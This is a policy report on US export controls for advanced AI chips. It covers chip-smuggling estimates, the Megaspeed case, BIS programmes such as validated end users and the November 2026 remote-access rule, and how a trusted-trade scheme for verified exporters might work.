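# Trusted trade in advanced chips: verified-exporter programmes and tracking chips from factory to disposal

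## Why exporters are being asked to show where their chips go

Under a trusted-trade regime, a government gives exporters easier treatment, such as quicker licences, in return for continuing evidence that their goods have stayed with approved buyers in approved places. In 2025 Kit Conklin proposed one for AI chips, the processors used to train and run AI models, in the Atlantic Council's *How the Chip Security Act could usher in an era*. His essay supported a bill that would require location checks on exported chips. When he wrote it, the United States had restricted sales of its best chips to China for almost three years, but smugglers were still delivering them there.

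### What the controls cover

An export licence is official permission to send a specific item to a specific buyer abroad. Most American goods don't need one. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, decides which civilian goods with military uses need a licence, rules on applications and investigates people who ship without permission. Whether an item needs a licence depends on what it is, the destination country, the buyer and the intended use, so an exporter may need a licence to send a server to one customer but not to send the same server to another.

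The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) brought advanced AI chips under this system in October 2022. It has described the aim as restricting China's ability to buy or manufacture chips critical for military advantage. BIS tightened the controls in October 2023. From then on, as Chris McGuire explains in the Council on Foreign Relations' *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2026), they blocked sales to companies headquartered in China, wherever those companies took delivery. In April 2025 BIS added a licence requirement for the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed to stay within the earlier limits. The government lifted that requirement three months later. In December 2025, according to BISI's *AI Chip Smuggling*, Washington announced that it would let American firms sell China some stronger chips, including Nvidia's H200.

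The latest change tightened the controls. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule in force since 19 November 2026, requires exporters to get a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a higher than normal risk of diversion. Diversion means moving a controlled chip to a place, owner or use that its export authorisation does not allow. Buyers with an American parent company are exempt if the exporter reports the sale. (The rule uses "Super Intelligence", or "SI", where older rules used "artificial intelligence", because an executive order changed the official term.) Before November, a Singapore company with no visible Chinese parent could receive the chips without a licence, so no official had to review the order in advance.

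American export rules still apply to chips after the first delivery, including chips that foreign factories make with American technology. They cover the export, a re-export from one foreign country to another, and a transfer to a new owner or use inside one country. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) quotes the official phrase for this, "the law follows the goods". A Malaysian reseller that sends restricted servers to Shenzhen without a licence breaks US law even if it never dealt with an American. BIS can impose civil penalties on such a firm on its own authority, but to arrest anyone, the Justice Department has to bring an indictment and win extradition.

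To trace a chip through a foreign company, officials need access to the company's records and perhaps a visit to its building, and both usually depend on the host country's cooperation. Washington has therefore pressed its partners to help. In March 2025 it asked Malaysia to monitor every shipment of Nvidia chips into the country, to ensure that servers reached their intended data centres (Fortune, 2025). That July, according to Free Malaysia Today's *US senator urges help for Malaysia to curb chip smuggling* (2025), Malaysia began to require permits for all exports, trans-shipments and transits of high-performance American chips.

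### From designer to data centre

Nvidia, the largest designer of AI chips, sells directly to some of the companies that will use them. Other customers buy finished servers from builders such as Super Micro, Dell, Lenovo or HPE, or buy through distributors. The few major distributors, including TD Synnex, Ingram Micro and Arrow Electronics, rarely sell to end customers. They supply a large number of resellers scattered around the world, many of them small. The chips end up in data centres, whose operators may use the computing power themselves or rent it out.

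Each firm on this route knows which firm it sold to, but often little about where the chips go after that. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told Tavenner (2026), in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, that a chip may pass through a server maker, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches its user, and that each sale gives smugglers an opportunity. Most of the chips that American companies sell abroad are made outside the United States, so American police and customs officers may never have physical access to them.

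BIS can see the shipment details that exporters file electronically before goods leave, and the quantities and end users named in licence applications. But as Avellar and Grunewald point out, these records show the total a customer has received over time, not what it has on its premises today. The recordkeeping rules that apply to most exporters do not require inventory logs. An official checking whether a particular batch of servers is still in Johor will have a record that they were sent there, but usually nothing later. Smugglers can also forge the documents or hide behind a chain of companies.

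### What a seller has to know

Nvidia and the server builders are not liable for what happens after a distributor or reseller sells the chips on, unless they had "knowledge" that the reseller meant to divert them. "Knowledge" here covers more than certainty. Under BIS guidance, a seller must inquire if it sees a "red flag", such as an order that does not fit the buyer's stated needs or a configuration that makes no sense for the declared location. A seller also may not "self-blind", for instance by telling sales staff to discourage customers from talking about end use. An exporter's checks on who a buyer is, who owns it and what it will do with the goods are called customer due diligence, or "know your customer".

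The November 2026 rule keeps this test and also requires a licence when exporters have "knowledge" that the chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that supplies large amounts of computing power to companies headquartered in China or certain other countries. As part of that duty, exporters must check who directly and indirectly owns their customers.

The standard is easy to defend as fair, since few people would punish a manufacturer for a crime a stranger commits three sales later. But it gives sellers only a weak incentive to track their chips after a sale. A seller that did its checks at the point of sale gains little legally from learning a year later where the chips are, and if it learns they were diverted, it may take on a new duty.

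In 2025 Nvidia's public position was that "there is no evidence of chip diversion", which Tom's Hardware quoted in a report that also described a healthy black market for Nvidia chips in China. On 3 December 2026 Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, abandoned that position before the Senate Banking Committee, telling its chairman that, "regretfully", he believed "computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*, 2026). It was his first public admission of the kind, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). He blamed a "very complicated" supply chain (The Straits Times, *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang acknowledges chip smuggling in bruising Senate grilling*, 2026) and said that Nvidia follows the export rules but cannot control how its chips move once customers have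 them.

Much of the questioning concerned Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company and a very large buyer of Nvidia hardware. Huang said he learned in 2024 that the US government was investigating whether Megaspeed was diverting chips to China. Nvidia later found that Megaspeed did not want some of the chips in its data centres looked into, and put the company on a "no-sell" list in June 2025. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. In his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), Huang said he believed Nvidia had sold no restricted chips to any customer "it believed was diverting or would divert chips to ...". He added that Nvidia had deployed a product called Fleet Intelligence to help detect smuggling, and that "no company alone can stop smuggling".

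Under the BIS guidance, a seller's sincere belief does not settle the matter if it passed over warning signs. McGuire lists several, drawing on reporting by the *New York Times*. In November 2023, three weeks after the United States barred sales of advanced chips to Chinese-headquartered firms worldwide, Megaspeed's ownership moved to a newly formed Singapore entity. Four days later it became a certified Nvidia cloud provider. It had no customers and no experience of running data centres, and it ended the year with $5.7 million in cash, yet it went on to buy billions of dollars' worth of chips. Whether Nvidia had "knowledge" in the legal sense is for investigators to establish. According to McGuire, other Nvidia customers reportedly kept supplying Megaspeed after June 2025 despite the no-sell list.

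Tim Scott, the committee's Republican chairman, raised the wider question in his opening statement of whether companies can be trusted with such technology "without perpetual oversight" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

### How many chips go astray

Senators pressed Huang on how many chips had gone to Megaspeed and, according to McGuire, got no clear answer. Nobody has a count of the chips that have reached China illegally. The few statistical estimates that exist are all extrapolated from known cases.

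The most often repeated estimate, 140,000 chips smuggled into China in 2024, comes from *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington research institute. CNAS ran a Monte Carlo simulation, drawing random values for each uncertain quantity thousands of times to get a range of results. It modelled two ways of smuggling. In one, shell companies buy small lots from resellers in third countries and re-export them. In the other, smugglers set up a working cloud company as a front, buy large volumes directly from server builders or chip makers, and send part of the stock to China. The 140,000 is the middle of a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand, and CNAS warns against reading it as a sum of confirmed cases.

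Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) extended the exercise to the end of 2025 and estimated the total in two ways. For the supply estimate, the research group started with public allegations from indictments and news investigations, which covered about 157,000 chips. It reduced this figure to allow for claims that may be false or overstated, then raised it to account for undetected smuggling. For the demand estimate, it multiplied the number of sellers in China's grey market by the volume each might handle. Together, the two estimates gave a median of 466,000 chips over 2024 and 2025, which is probably the source of the "over 450,000" that Tavenner and others cite. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, had earlier estimated a somewhat lower total.

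| Median number of chips smuggled to China (90% range) | 2024 | 2025 | Both years |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 136,000 (17,000–772,000) | – | – |
| ChinaTalk | – | 216,000 (123,000–388,000) | 378,000 (191,000–1,012,000) |
| Epoch AI | 169,000 (66,000–440,000) | 280,000 (110,000–751,000) | 466,000 (211,000–1,086,000) |

The three estimates are not independent, so they agree more closely than their evidence warrants. ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure for 2024, and Epoch AI took its assumptions about the number and size of Chinese sellers largely from CNAS. Epoch AI's supply-side estimate is more independent, but it rests on a guess about how much smuggling is discovered. Epoch AI assumed between 10 and 80 percent, with a central value of 25 percent, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud.

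Two cases account for more than four-fifths of the chips in Epoch AI's list of allegations, and no court has ruled on either. One is the 2026 indictment of three men connected with Super Micro, concerning $2.5 billion worth of servers. Prosecutors explicitly state that $510 million worth reached China, though other passages of the indictment suggest a good deal more. The other case is Megaspeed, which imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors. Nvidia could later find about 86,000 of them. Epoch AI's simulation allows for none of the missing 50,000 having gone to China. Even so, the low end of its range is over 200,000 chips in two years, and only a very sceptical reading of the evidence would make the problem small.

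Records of individual sales show the routes better than the volume. In *Covert Compute*, a report for the Washington non-profit C4ADS, Kondi (2026) used Chinese government records, Southeast Asian trade data and company registers to map three routes. In the first, Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips for $1.7 million between July 2025 and January 2026, mostly hidden inside much larger contracts with little-known suppliers. In the second, traders moved 50 shipments worth about $13.4 million through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. The third uses companies with opaque ownership. The example is again Megaspeed, which had $4.6 billion of imports and whose owners may have ties to China.

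The documented trade on the first two routes totals about $15 million, a tiny fraction of the statistical models' estimates. Kondi counted only chips that the documents name, and says the findings almost certainly understate the trade. It is also possible that small traders matter much less than a few large fronts, as Epoch AI's list of cases suggests. That would help anyone designing a tracking scheme, since a handful of big buyers is easier to watch than thousands of resellers.

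### How little officials check

Officials have traditionally found out where goods have gone through end-use checks, which are visits or inquiries after export to confirm that the goods are where the exporter declared and that the buyer is using them as promised. In June 2026 the Commerce Department's inspector general, its internal auditor, published a review of these checks in China and Hong Kong. The review, summarised in *When Oversight Findings Lead to More Oversight* (Salehi, 2026), found that BIS checks less than 1 percent of the items exported there each year. Managers did not always make sure that staff carried out approved checks or that anyone reviewed the results on time. The inspector general recommended, and BIS agreed, that supervisors should follow each check from approval to closure, open investigations when the findings call for them, and report regularly to the bureau's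 leadership on unfinished cases.

The audit covers all controlled goods, not just AI chips, and it concerns China and Hong Kong, whereas most known chip cases begin with a lawful delivery elsewhere. It therefore does not measure how often anyone inspects a data centre in Malaysia. According to Conklin, BIS had only one export-control officer for all of Southeast Asia when he wrote. Limited funding explains much of this. CNAS put the bureau's total budget at $191 million in 2025, with about $55 million for export enforcement. It estimated that smugglers in just three reported cases probably made $140 million in profit. The administration has since asked Congress for $450 million for the bureau in fiscal year 2027, which Avellar and Grunewald think would still leave a gap.

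### Conklin's proposal

Conklin's case for trusted trade centres on checking chips remotely when officials cannot visit them. Software on each exported chip would confirm its location, for example by timing its replies to a trusted server, and an exporter that found a chip outside its authorised destination would have to notify BIS. He accepts that knowing a chip's location is not enough to tell what it is being used for or by whom, so he would add continuous monitoring of who owns and runs the data centre, how it behaves, and how well it controls remote access to its computers. A "monitor" from outside government would work alongside BIS and the chip company. He argues that location checks and what he calls lifecycle tracking would together let companies demonstrate responsible conduct "without sacrificing speed, scale, or profitability".

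Conklin is also senior vice president for risk and compliance at Exiger, which sells software and services for screening suppliers and monitoring supply chains. He discloses the post in the essay and says the views are his own. A rule requiring chip exporters to monitor their customers continuously would expand the market for what Exiger sells, and a firm like it could well serve as an outside monitor. This is a reason to check his numbers carefully, though it doesn't make him wrong.

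Conklin's "estimated 140,000" smuggled chips in 2024 matches the CNAS median, but he omits the range around it. He also claims, without naming a source, that half of the processors shipped to Malaysia in May 2025 ended up in China. Trade data make this hard to believe, though they don't refute it. Malaysia imported $2.74 billion worth of graphics processors in April 2025, according to Taiwanese figures in Tom's Hardware's *GPU imports to Malaysia surge by 3,400% in 2025*. If May was similar, half would be nearly $1.4 billion in one month. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* compares the two countries' customs records for the whole of 2024 and 2025. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of matching exports. The gap of about $3.2 billion fits large-scale smuggling, but if Conklin is right, May 2025 alone would account for more than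 two-fifths of it. The true total could be higher, since smugglers have labelled shipments as tea or toys and some contraband surely escaped Chinese customs too.

Conklin also gives no figures to support the promise about speed, scale and profitability, such as a cost per chip or an estimate of staff time. He presents the scheme as a way to avoid sending more BIS officers to Southeast Asia, but later says the bureau will need more money, technology and dedicated staff to monitor millions of data points a day and follow up on suspicious ones. Some of the work would move from inspectors abroad to analysts at home, and some to the exporters.

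The essay is vaguest about what exporters would get in return. In a trusted-trade regime, exporters provide evidence in exchange for easier treatment. The essay describes the evidence in some detail, but it names no licence that a verified exporter could skip and no deadline by which BIS would have to respond. This omission matters because a company that tracks its chips will sometimes learn that one has moved, and it can then no longer claim ignorance under the knowledge standard. Exporters have reason to accept that exposure only if the government offers a worthwhile benefit, which it has reason to do only if the evidence is harder to fake than the current paperwork.

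## Existing programmes that give trusted firms faster treatment

Several existing programmes offer lighter checks in return for evidence of good conduct, and they show what a verified exporter might gain. Officials vet the firm that ships the goods in some programmes, and a foreign buyer, a particular building or a whole country in others. The benefits vary considerably in value and in how easily a government can withdraw them.

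### Customs programmes for trusted traders

The best-known American example is the Customs-Trade Partnership Against Terrorism (C-TPAT), which the US customs service started in November 2001 to make it harder to hide a weapon in imported cargo. Importers, carriers, customs brokers and some foreign manufacturers can join. An applicant describes how it guards its buildings, seals its containers, screens its staff and checks its business partners. Customs officers review the description, aim to visit the firm within a year, and return at least every four years.

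In return, officers are supposed to inspect members' cargo less often and to move it to the front of the queue when they do. The SAFE Port Act of 2006 set three levels of benefits. A firm that has passed only the paper review gets a limited reduction in the risk score that customs computers give its shipments. A firm that has also passed a visit gets fewer inspections, and one that goes beyond the minimum standard gets fewer still. Customs can withhold benefits from a member whose security weakens, and it must suspend or expel one that supplies false information. The member can appeal.

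Many other countries run similar schemes for "authorised economic operators", based on standards that the World Customs Organization adopted in 2005. The European Union's scheme, which dates from 2008, requires firms to be solvent and to have a clean customs and tax record and reliable bookkeeping. Firms that want the security status also need secure premises. The EU and the United States have recognised each other's members since 2012.

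Evidence that members' goods move faster is weak, at least for C-TPAT. In 2017 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, analysed data the customs service had collected since 2012 on how often it examined or held members' and non-members' shipments, and how long it took to process them. The first analysis did not show members consistently doing better. When the auditors raised this, the programme's managers said the data were unreliable. The auditors concluded that the customs service could not be sure its members had received the benefits it advertised. Members may well have been getting faster treatment, but after fifteen years nobody could demonstrate it. A chip programme could avoid this problem by recording decision times for members and non-members from its first day.

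C-TPAT also deals with an easier problem. It protects cargo on its way into the United States, and customs officers can open the container when it arrives. With AI chips, the risk begins after delivery to a foreign buyer, often in a country where the exporter has no staff.

European export licensing comes closer to the idea of a verified exporter. Under the EU's 2021 regulation on goods with both civilian and military uses, a national authority can grant one exporter a "global" authorisation, which covers a category of goods going to several named buyers or countries for up to two years. The exporter normally needs an internal compliance programme, meaning written procedures, trained staff and checks on customers. It can then ship repeatedly without applying each time. American policy on chips has mostly vetted the buyer instead of the exporter.

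### Validated end users

The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) created its validated end user (VEU) programme in June 2007. The bureau's *Revocation of Validated End-User Authorizations in the People's Republic of China* (2025) explains that a committee from the Departments of Commerce, State, Defense and Energy reviews each candidate. If the committee approves a buyer, BIS publishes the buyer's name, the approved sites and the goods they may receive. Any supplier can then ship those goods to those sites without a licence. Suppliers do not have to qualify, but they must first get an end-use certificate from the buyer.

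For most of its history, the programme served buyers in China and India. Applicants had to show that they had complied with US export controls and agree to on-site reviews by American officials. The members with the most at stake were chip factories in China run by Samsung and SK Hynix of South Korea and TSMC of Taiwan. These factories need a constant supply of American machines and parts. In 2023 the Biden administration widened the programme to let a few foreign chipmakers import most American goods, software and technology without licences.

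BIS ended the arrangement two years later. In August 2025 it announced that it would remove Samsung's and SK Hynix's Chinese subsidiaries, as well as a factory in Dalian still listed under Intel's name although SK Hynix had bought the business. The removals took effect on 31 December, when TSMC's factory in Nanjing also lost its status.

*Department of Commerce Closes Export Controls Loophole for Foreign-Owned Semiconductor Fabs* (2025), from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), calls the programme a "Biden-era loophole" and objects that no American-owned factory in China had the same privilege. BIS did not accuse any of these companies of diverting goods or breaking the programme's conditions. The companies had 120 days to obtain licences. BIS said it intended to approve licences to run the existing factories, but not to expand them or upgrade their technology.

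BIS expected the change to produce 1,000 more licence applications a year, adding 495 hours of paperwork, or just under half an hour per application. This estimate leaves out the wait for a decision, which is likely to matter far more to a factory that needs a replacement part.

The companies ended up with something between a standing exemption and a licence for every shipment. According to The Standard's *US approves Samsung SK Hynix chipmaking tool shipments to China for 2026*, Washington gave the two Korean firms annual licences for chipmaking equipment. TSMC also received one, and said in a statement that suppliers could serve its Nanjing factory "without the need for individual vendor licenses" (Cao, 2025, *US Grants TSMC License for Chipmaking Tool Exports to China*).

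An annual licence preserves much of the convenience, but the holder must reapply every year, which gives Washington regular leverage. In 2026, for example, SK Hynix wanted to bring American equipment into its Dalian plant, raise production there and use the revenue to help pay for a possible $45 billion investment in New York. Lee (2026), citing a Reuters report, writes in *US chip strategy can't succeed without South Korea* that the Commerce Department was reluctant to authorise the equipment because it might expand or upgrade the Chinese site.

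The Korean firms lost their status because the government changed its policy, and better conduct would not have prevented that. A chip exporter deciding whether to pay for years of tracking would have to allow for the same risk. A benefit that a new administration can cancel with four months' notice, without alleging misconduct, is worth less than one that lasts for a fixed term or that officials can withdraw only on stated grounds.

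### The Data Center VEU

In September 2024 BIS extended the VEU model to data centres that wanted AI chips. The rule, published in the Federal Register as *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024), took effect on 2 October. It applied in countries where advanced chips needed a licence, except those under a US arms embargo, such as China. An approved data centre could receive chips and almost any other controlled equipment it needed. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, a trade law firm, says data centres undergo strict vetting at the start in exchange for one general authorisation instead of many individual licences.

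The application is the most detailed account BIS has given of what a trustworthy chip buyer should look like. A candidate had to provide:

- a list of its current and potential customers, unless a law or some other exceptional circumstance prevented it;
- an account of its dealings with organisations on US sanctions and export blacklists;
- a description of physical security and access controls at every location that would hold the chips;
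- an information security plan, which had to cover logging, staff vetting, incident reporting, and how much computing power each intended use required;
- a description of its network and service providers;
- a plan to keep prohibited technology and suppliers out of its supply chain;
- an overview of its export-control training and compliance procedures.

Cloud companies also had to explain how they checked their tenants' identities and controlled access. In addition to the application, the agencies considered whether the host government had given Washington assurances about the safe and secure use of the technology, so the government had to approach the Commerce and State Departments on the company's behalf. A well-run company might never have been approved if its country had poor relations with Washington or a slow foreign ministry.

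Approval would come as a letter listing the permitted goods and the conditions, which BIS would adapt to the risk. Possible conditions included barring people who worked for blacklisted organisations and limiting the computing power supplied to countries of concern. The data centre could move chips only between its own approved sites and would need separate permission to pass them to anyone else.

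Twice a year, the data centre had to report to BIS on its current inventory of goods received under the programme, the dates they arrived and who received them, how it was using its computing power, and who its customers were. Firms that re-exported goods to it also had to report twice a year, giving quantities, values and any intermediaries. American officials could inspect the records on site. These duties would have filled much of the gap in inventory records that Avellar and Grunewald describe. But the evidence still came from the data centre's own records, backed by the possibility of an inspection. A manager willing to sell servers secretly could also falsify an inventory, and could ship many chips in the six months between reports.

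It is unclear whether any data centre ever obtained the status. BIS would have to add any approved centre to the same public list as the chip factories, but it does not appear to have announced any approvals. The original version had little time to attract applicants, because BIS rewrote it three and a half months later. In 2026, when the government wanted to let selected buyers in the United Arab Emirates receive chips without licences, it created a new list for them. The 2024 rule is therefore useful as a checklist, but it is not proof that the approach works.

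### Quotas under the AI Diffusion Rule

The Biden administration rewrote the programme in the AI Diffusion Rule, which it issued in its last days, in January 2025. The rule would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide and sorted countries into three groups. The United States and 18 close partners would have faced few restrictions. Countries under arms embargoes would have remained largely shut out. All other countries, including Singapore, India and the Gulf states, would have faced quotas.

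The quotas used total processing performance (TPP), the measure of computing power in US export rules. For most AI chips, TPP is the number of operations a chip can perform per second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each value it works on. Nvidia's H100 performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 989 × 16, or 15,824. The rule would have let each country in the middle group import about 790 million TPP through 2027, or roughly 50,000 H100s. Small orders, up to about 1,700 H100s per buyer each year, would not have counted towards the limit.

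Trusted buyers could exceed the country quota. The rule split the Data Center VEU in two, as Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg explain. A "universal" validated end user, from the United States or one of its close partners, needed only one authorisation to build data centres in any country not under embargo. It had to keep at least three-quarters of its AI computing power at home or in partner countries, and could place no more than 7 percent in any one country of the middle group. A "national" validated end user could come from any country not under embargo, but needed approval for specified locations. Its limit in each country would have risen in stages to about 320,000 H100s by the end of 2027.

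A company in the middle group that passed the checks could thus have obtained several times its whole country's ordinary quota. No other American programme has offered foreign firms so much for accepting close supervision. Through the rule, the United States also told dozens of friendly governments that their companies needed such supervision, while companies from 18 favoured partners could obtain much wider permission.

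In May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. According to Kharon, a firm that sells sanctions and export-control data, BIS said the rule would have damaged relations with dozens of countries "by downgrading them to second-tier status". Nvidia had also opposed it. BIS promised a replacement, but its head told Congress in July 2026 that the administration no longer planned one, according to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026).

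For a year and a half, companies had to work with a rule that BIS had said it would ignore but had not repealed. The law firm Pillsbury notes that Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the Comptroller General, who heads the Government Accountability Office, to rule formally on the legal status of the press release that announced the change. BIS finally repealed the regulations in November 2026.

### Conditions for selling to China

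In January 2026 BIS opened a narrow route for selling China processors about as powerful as Nvidia's H200 or AMD's MI325X. BIS had presumed it would refuse applications to export these chips, but it now considers them case by case if the exporter meets a set of conditions. The route covers only shipments from the United States. BIS still presumes it will refuse applications to re-export the same chips to China from a third country or to transfer them within China.

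Wilson Sonsini's *A Mixed Bag of Chips* (2026) lists what an exporter must show, including several conditions that protect American buyers. The exporter must confirm that sales to China will not delay US orders or take up factory capacity needed for them. The total computing power it sends to China may not exceed half of what it has shipped to customers in the United States. An exporter that had shipped 100,000 H200s to American customers, for example, could send up to 50,000 to China.

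An independent laboratory headquartered in the United States must also test a sample from every shipment, on US soil, to confirm that the chips perform as the licence application states. The exporter must describe how it will verify the customer and what physical security will prevent unauthorised remote use. If the buyer plans to rent out the computing power, the exporter must list the intended remote users from China, Russia, Iran and five other places, and show that neither the buyer nor any of those users is military.

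The laboratory test is the strictest of these checks because someone other than the seller carries it out before the goods leave. It establishes what the chip is but can't show where it is a month later. Most of the evidence about the customer consists of the exporter's own statements and plans. The exporter gets only a chance of approval and has to pay for it. Chips that come to the United States for testing incur a 25 percent import tariff. The government uses this tariff to collect the share of revenue that, as Baker McKenzie notes, President Trump had demanded for allowing the sales.

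### A list of approved buyers in the United Arab Emirates

The most generous current arrangement covers exports to the United Arab Emirates (UAE). Since 10 July 2026, exporters have been able to send advanced chips there without a licence if the final recipient and every end user appear on a list in the regulations. Sales to anyone else in the country still need a licence. Morgan Lewis describes three groups on the list: UAE government agencies, local subsidiaries of certain large American cloud companies, and two Emirati AI companies.

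A commercial firm that wants to join asks BIS for an advisory opinion. BIS then weighs American security and foreign policy interests, taking into account the firm's compliance record and its ability to prevent misuse. Some Emirati companies had already built security and anti-diversion systems to meet the terms of earlier authorisations, and Morgan Lewis expects these systems to shape what the US government asks of others in the region.

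The two Emirati companies keep their place only until 6 April 2027, unless BIS decides otherwise or they "become US companies" by then. The rule does not define that phrase, which could mean moving a headquarters, selling a majority stake or registering an American parent. These would give the US government very different degrees of control. The companies have a clear incentive to become American, and the rule as Morgan Lewis describes it gives them no comparable way to keep their place through a good record.

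Sellers to listed buyers are still subject to the knowledge standard, which includes awareness of a high probability that a violation has occurred or will occur. Morgan Lewis thinks other Gulf states and strategic partners may get similar arrangements.

### The rule in force since November 2026

The rule of 19 November 2026 is now the baseline for any trusted-trade proposal. It introduced export licences for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil but exempted buyers with an American parent company. The Secretary of Commerce can add countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the President's national security adviser. The Bureau of Industry and Security threatens import restrictions and tighter licensing against governments that tolerate evasion.

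The rule also closes a large gap that let Chinese companies rent chips in other countries that they could not legally buy. BIS had advised in 2009, and confirmed in 2014, that providing computing power over the internet was not an export, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Under the new rule, data centres that serve companies from China, Macau or countries under a US arms embargo need a licence once they supply more than 12,000,000 TPP.

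The limit allows at most 758 H100s, which total 11,994,592 TPP at 15,824 TPP each. That is about 95 servers with eight chips in each, a small installation by the standards of current AI training. Nvidia's newer B200 has a TPP of about 36,000, so the limit allows only about 333 of them, and it will allow fewer chips with each new generation.

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that BIS adds together "linked data centers", so operators can't avoid the limit by spreading the work over several buildings. Linked data centers are facilities networked to share resources and balance their workloads. Building the chips into a foreign-made server doesn't avoid the limit either, because the usual allowance for foreign products with a small share of American content does not apply. The rule makes an exception for the recommendation systems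 that online shops and social media companies run.

A data centre's owner or operator also needs a licence if the centre buys chips for permitted customers and later starts renting more than the limit to Chinese companies. Centres that were already doing so when the rule appeared have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". To comply, an operator has to know who its customers are, who owns them and how much computing power each uses. The Data Center VEU would have required it to report much of this information twice a year. The new rule places this burden on every operator and offers no faster treatment to those that handle it well.

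BIS also cut back a fast track for companies further up the supply chain. Factories that make or package advanced processors must presume that a chip is a restricted data-centre product unless they can show otherwise. One way to show this was to have an approved packaging company handle the chip. According to 이 (2026), in *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려*, an article in South Korea's *Electronic Times*, BIS sharply narrowed this route to stop Chinese firms from obtaining advanced chips through shell companies in third countries, and the change may hurt Samsung's contract chipmaking and Korean packagers. The remaining routes depend on where the chip's designer, or the designer's ultimate parent, is based. As with the VEU factories, approved firms lost much of the value of their status because of a risk posed by other companies.

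The effect on the Data Center VEU is unclear. The November rule amends the part of the regulations that contains the programme, but its summary does not mention the programme. The split into universal and national users came from the AI Diffusion Rule, so it presumably disappeared when BIS repealed that rule, leaving the simpler 2024 version. If that version survives, it may have become more useful, because it was open to data centres in all non-embargoed countries where advanced chips need a licence, which now include Malaysia, Singapore and the other three. BIS could settle this with a short notice on whether it will accept applications from those five countries.

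### Nationality or conduct

| Programme | Whom officials vet | Main benefit | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| C-TPAT | Importers, carriers and others in the supply chain | Fewer and quicker inspections | Failed review or false information |
| VEU for chip factories | Buyer and named sites | No licence for listed goods | Committee decision; in 2025, a change of policy |
| Data Center VEU | Buyer and site, with host-government assurances | No licence for chips and related equipment | Committee decision |
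| January 2026 China rule | Each application, with tests of the chips | Case-by-case review instead of presumed refusal | Covers only what each licence allows |
| UAE list | Named buyers | No licence for chips | Change to the list; in April 2027 for two firms |
| November 2026 exclusion | Nobody in advance; the buyer needs a US headquarters or parent | No country-based licence in five countries | Loss of the US parent, or a new rule |

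C-TPAT and the Data Center VEU base trust on a firm's conduct, such as securing its premises and keeping good records, while the November exclusion bases it on where the firm's parent company is located. American chip controls have treated a headquarters in China as a reason for distrust since November 2023, when, according to Baker McKenzie, the licence requirement for buyers headquartered there took effect.

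Judging a data centre by its parent company's nationality has practical advantages. An exporter can usually look up the parent in a day, whereas a proper review of the data centre takes specialists and a visit. If the parent is American, investigators can also demand its records, fine it and prosecute its executives without asking a foreign government for help. With so few officers abroad, BIS could hardly have inspected every American-owned data centre in Malaysia before allowing it to receive chips.

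But the location of a company's parent is poor evidence of where its chips are. The men charged in the 2026 smuggling indictment were connected with Super Micro, an American company. Ownership can also change quickly, as Megaspeed's did in 2023, and a smuggler who needs an American parent can try to register one. The ownership checks in the November rule should catch crude attempts, but they depend on company registers, which in many places do not reveal the real owner. The exporter's report on each exempt sale also helps, but it is a record of delivery, and BIS already has that kind of evidence.

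Basing licence requirements on nationality also does nothing to encourage better tracking. A Singapore company that can account for every processor needs a licence, while an American competitor in the same country with careless records does not. The Singapore company can't easily escape the requirement by improving its controls. The AI Diffusion Rule at least let foreign firms qualify for more chips through good conduct, although it favoured companies from partner countries and capped the number others could get.

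Combining the two approaches would probably work better than using either alone. Officials could use a buyer's ownership to decide how closely to examine it, and continuing evidence about its chips to decide whether it keeps its easier treatment. None of the American programmes for AI chips treats exporters this way. Nvidia or Dell can benefit when BIS approves one of their customers, but neither gets a faster licence for knowing where its chips went last year.

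## Deciding which exporters qualify

To reward exporters for knowing where their chips went, BIS would first have to find out which ones know. It has never written an admission procedure for exporters of AI chips, though its 2024 checklist for data centres includes some of the same points. A sensible procedure would require six things: a working compliance programme, customer checks that identify ultimate owners, matching duties on distributors and resellers, accurate shipment records, a full account of past violations, and consent to audit. A careless or dishonest firm can produce paperwork for all six, so officials would need to look for evidence that is hard to fake.

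### The compliance programme

BIS has long helped exporters set up internal compliance programmes. Its *Export Management & Compliance Program Audit Module* (2009), for example, is a self-assessment tool for creating a programme or finding weaknesses in an existing one. A good compliance manual is weak evidence that an applicant should qualify, because any applicant can copy one.

A firm's compliance programme is more credible if it has cost the firm money. Officials could ask which ten orders compliance staff stopped most recently, why they stopped them, and whether the same buyers later got the goods through another sales office. A firm that has shipped thousands of servers to Southeast Asia and never refused an order may have excellent customers, but more likely nobody there has the power to refuse one.

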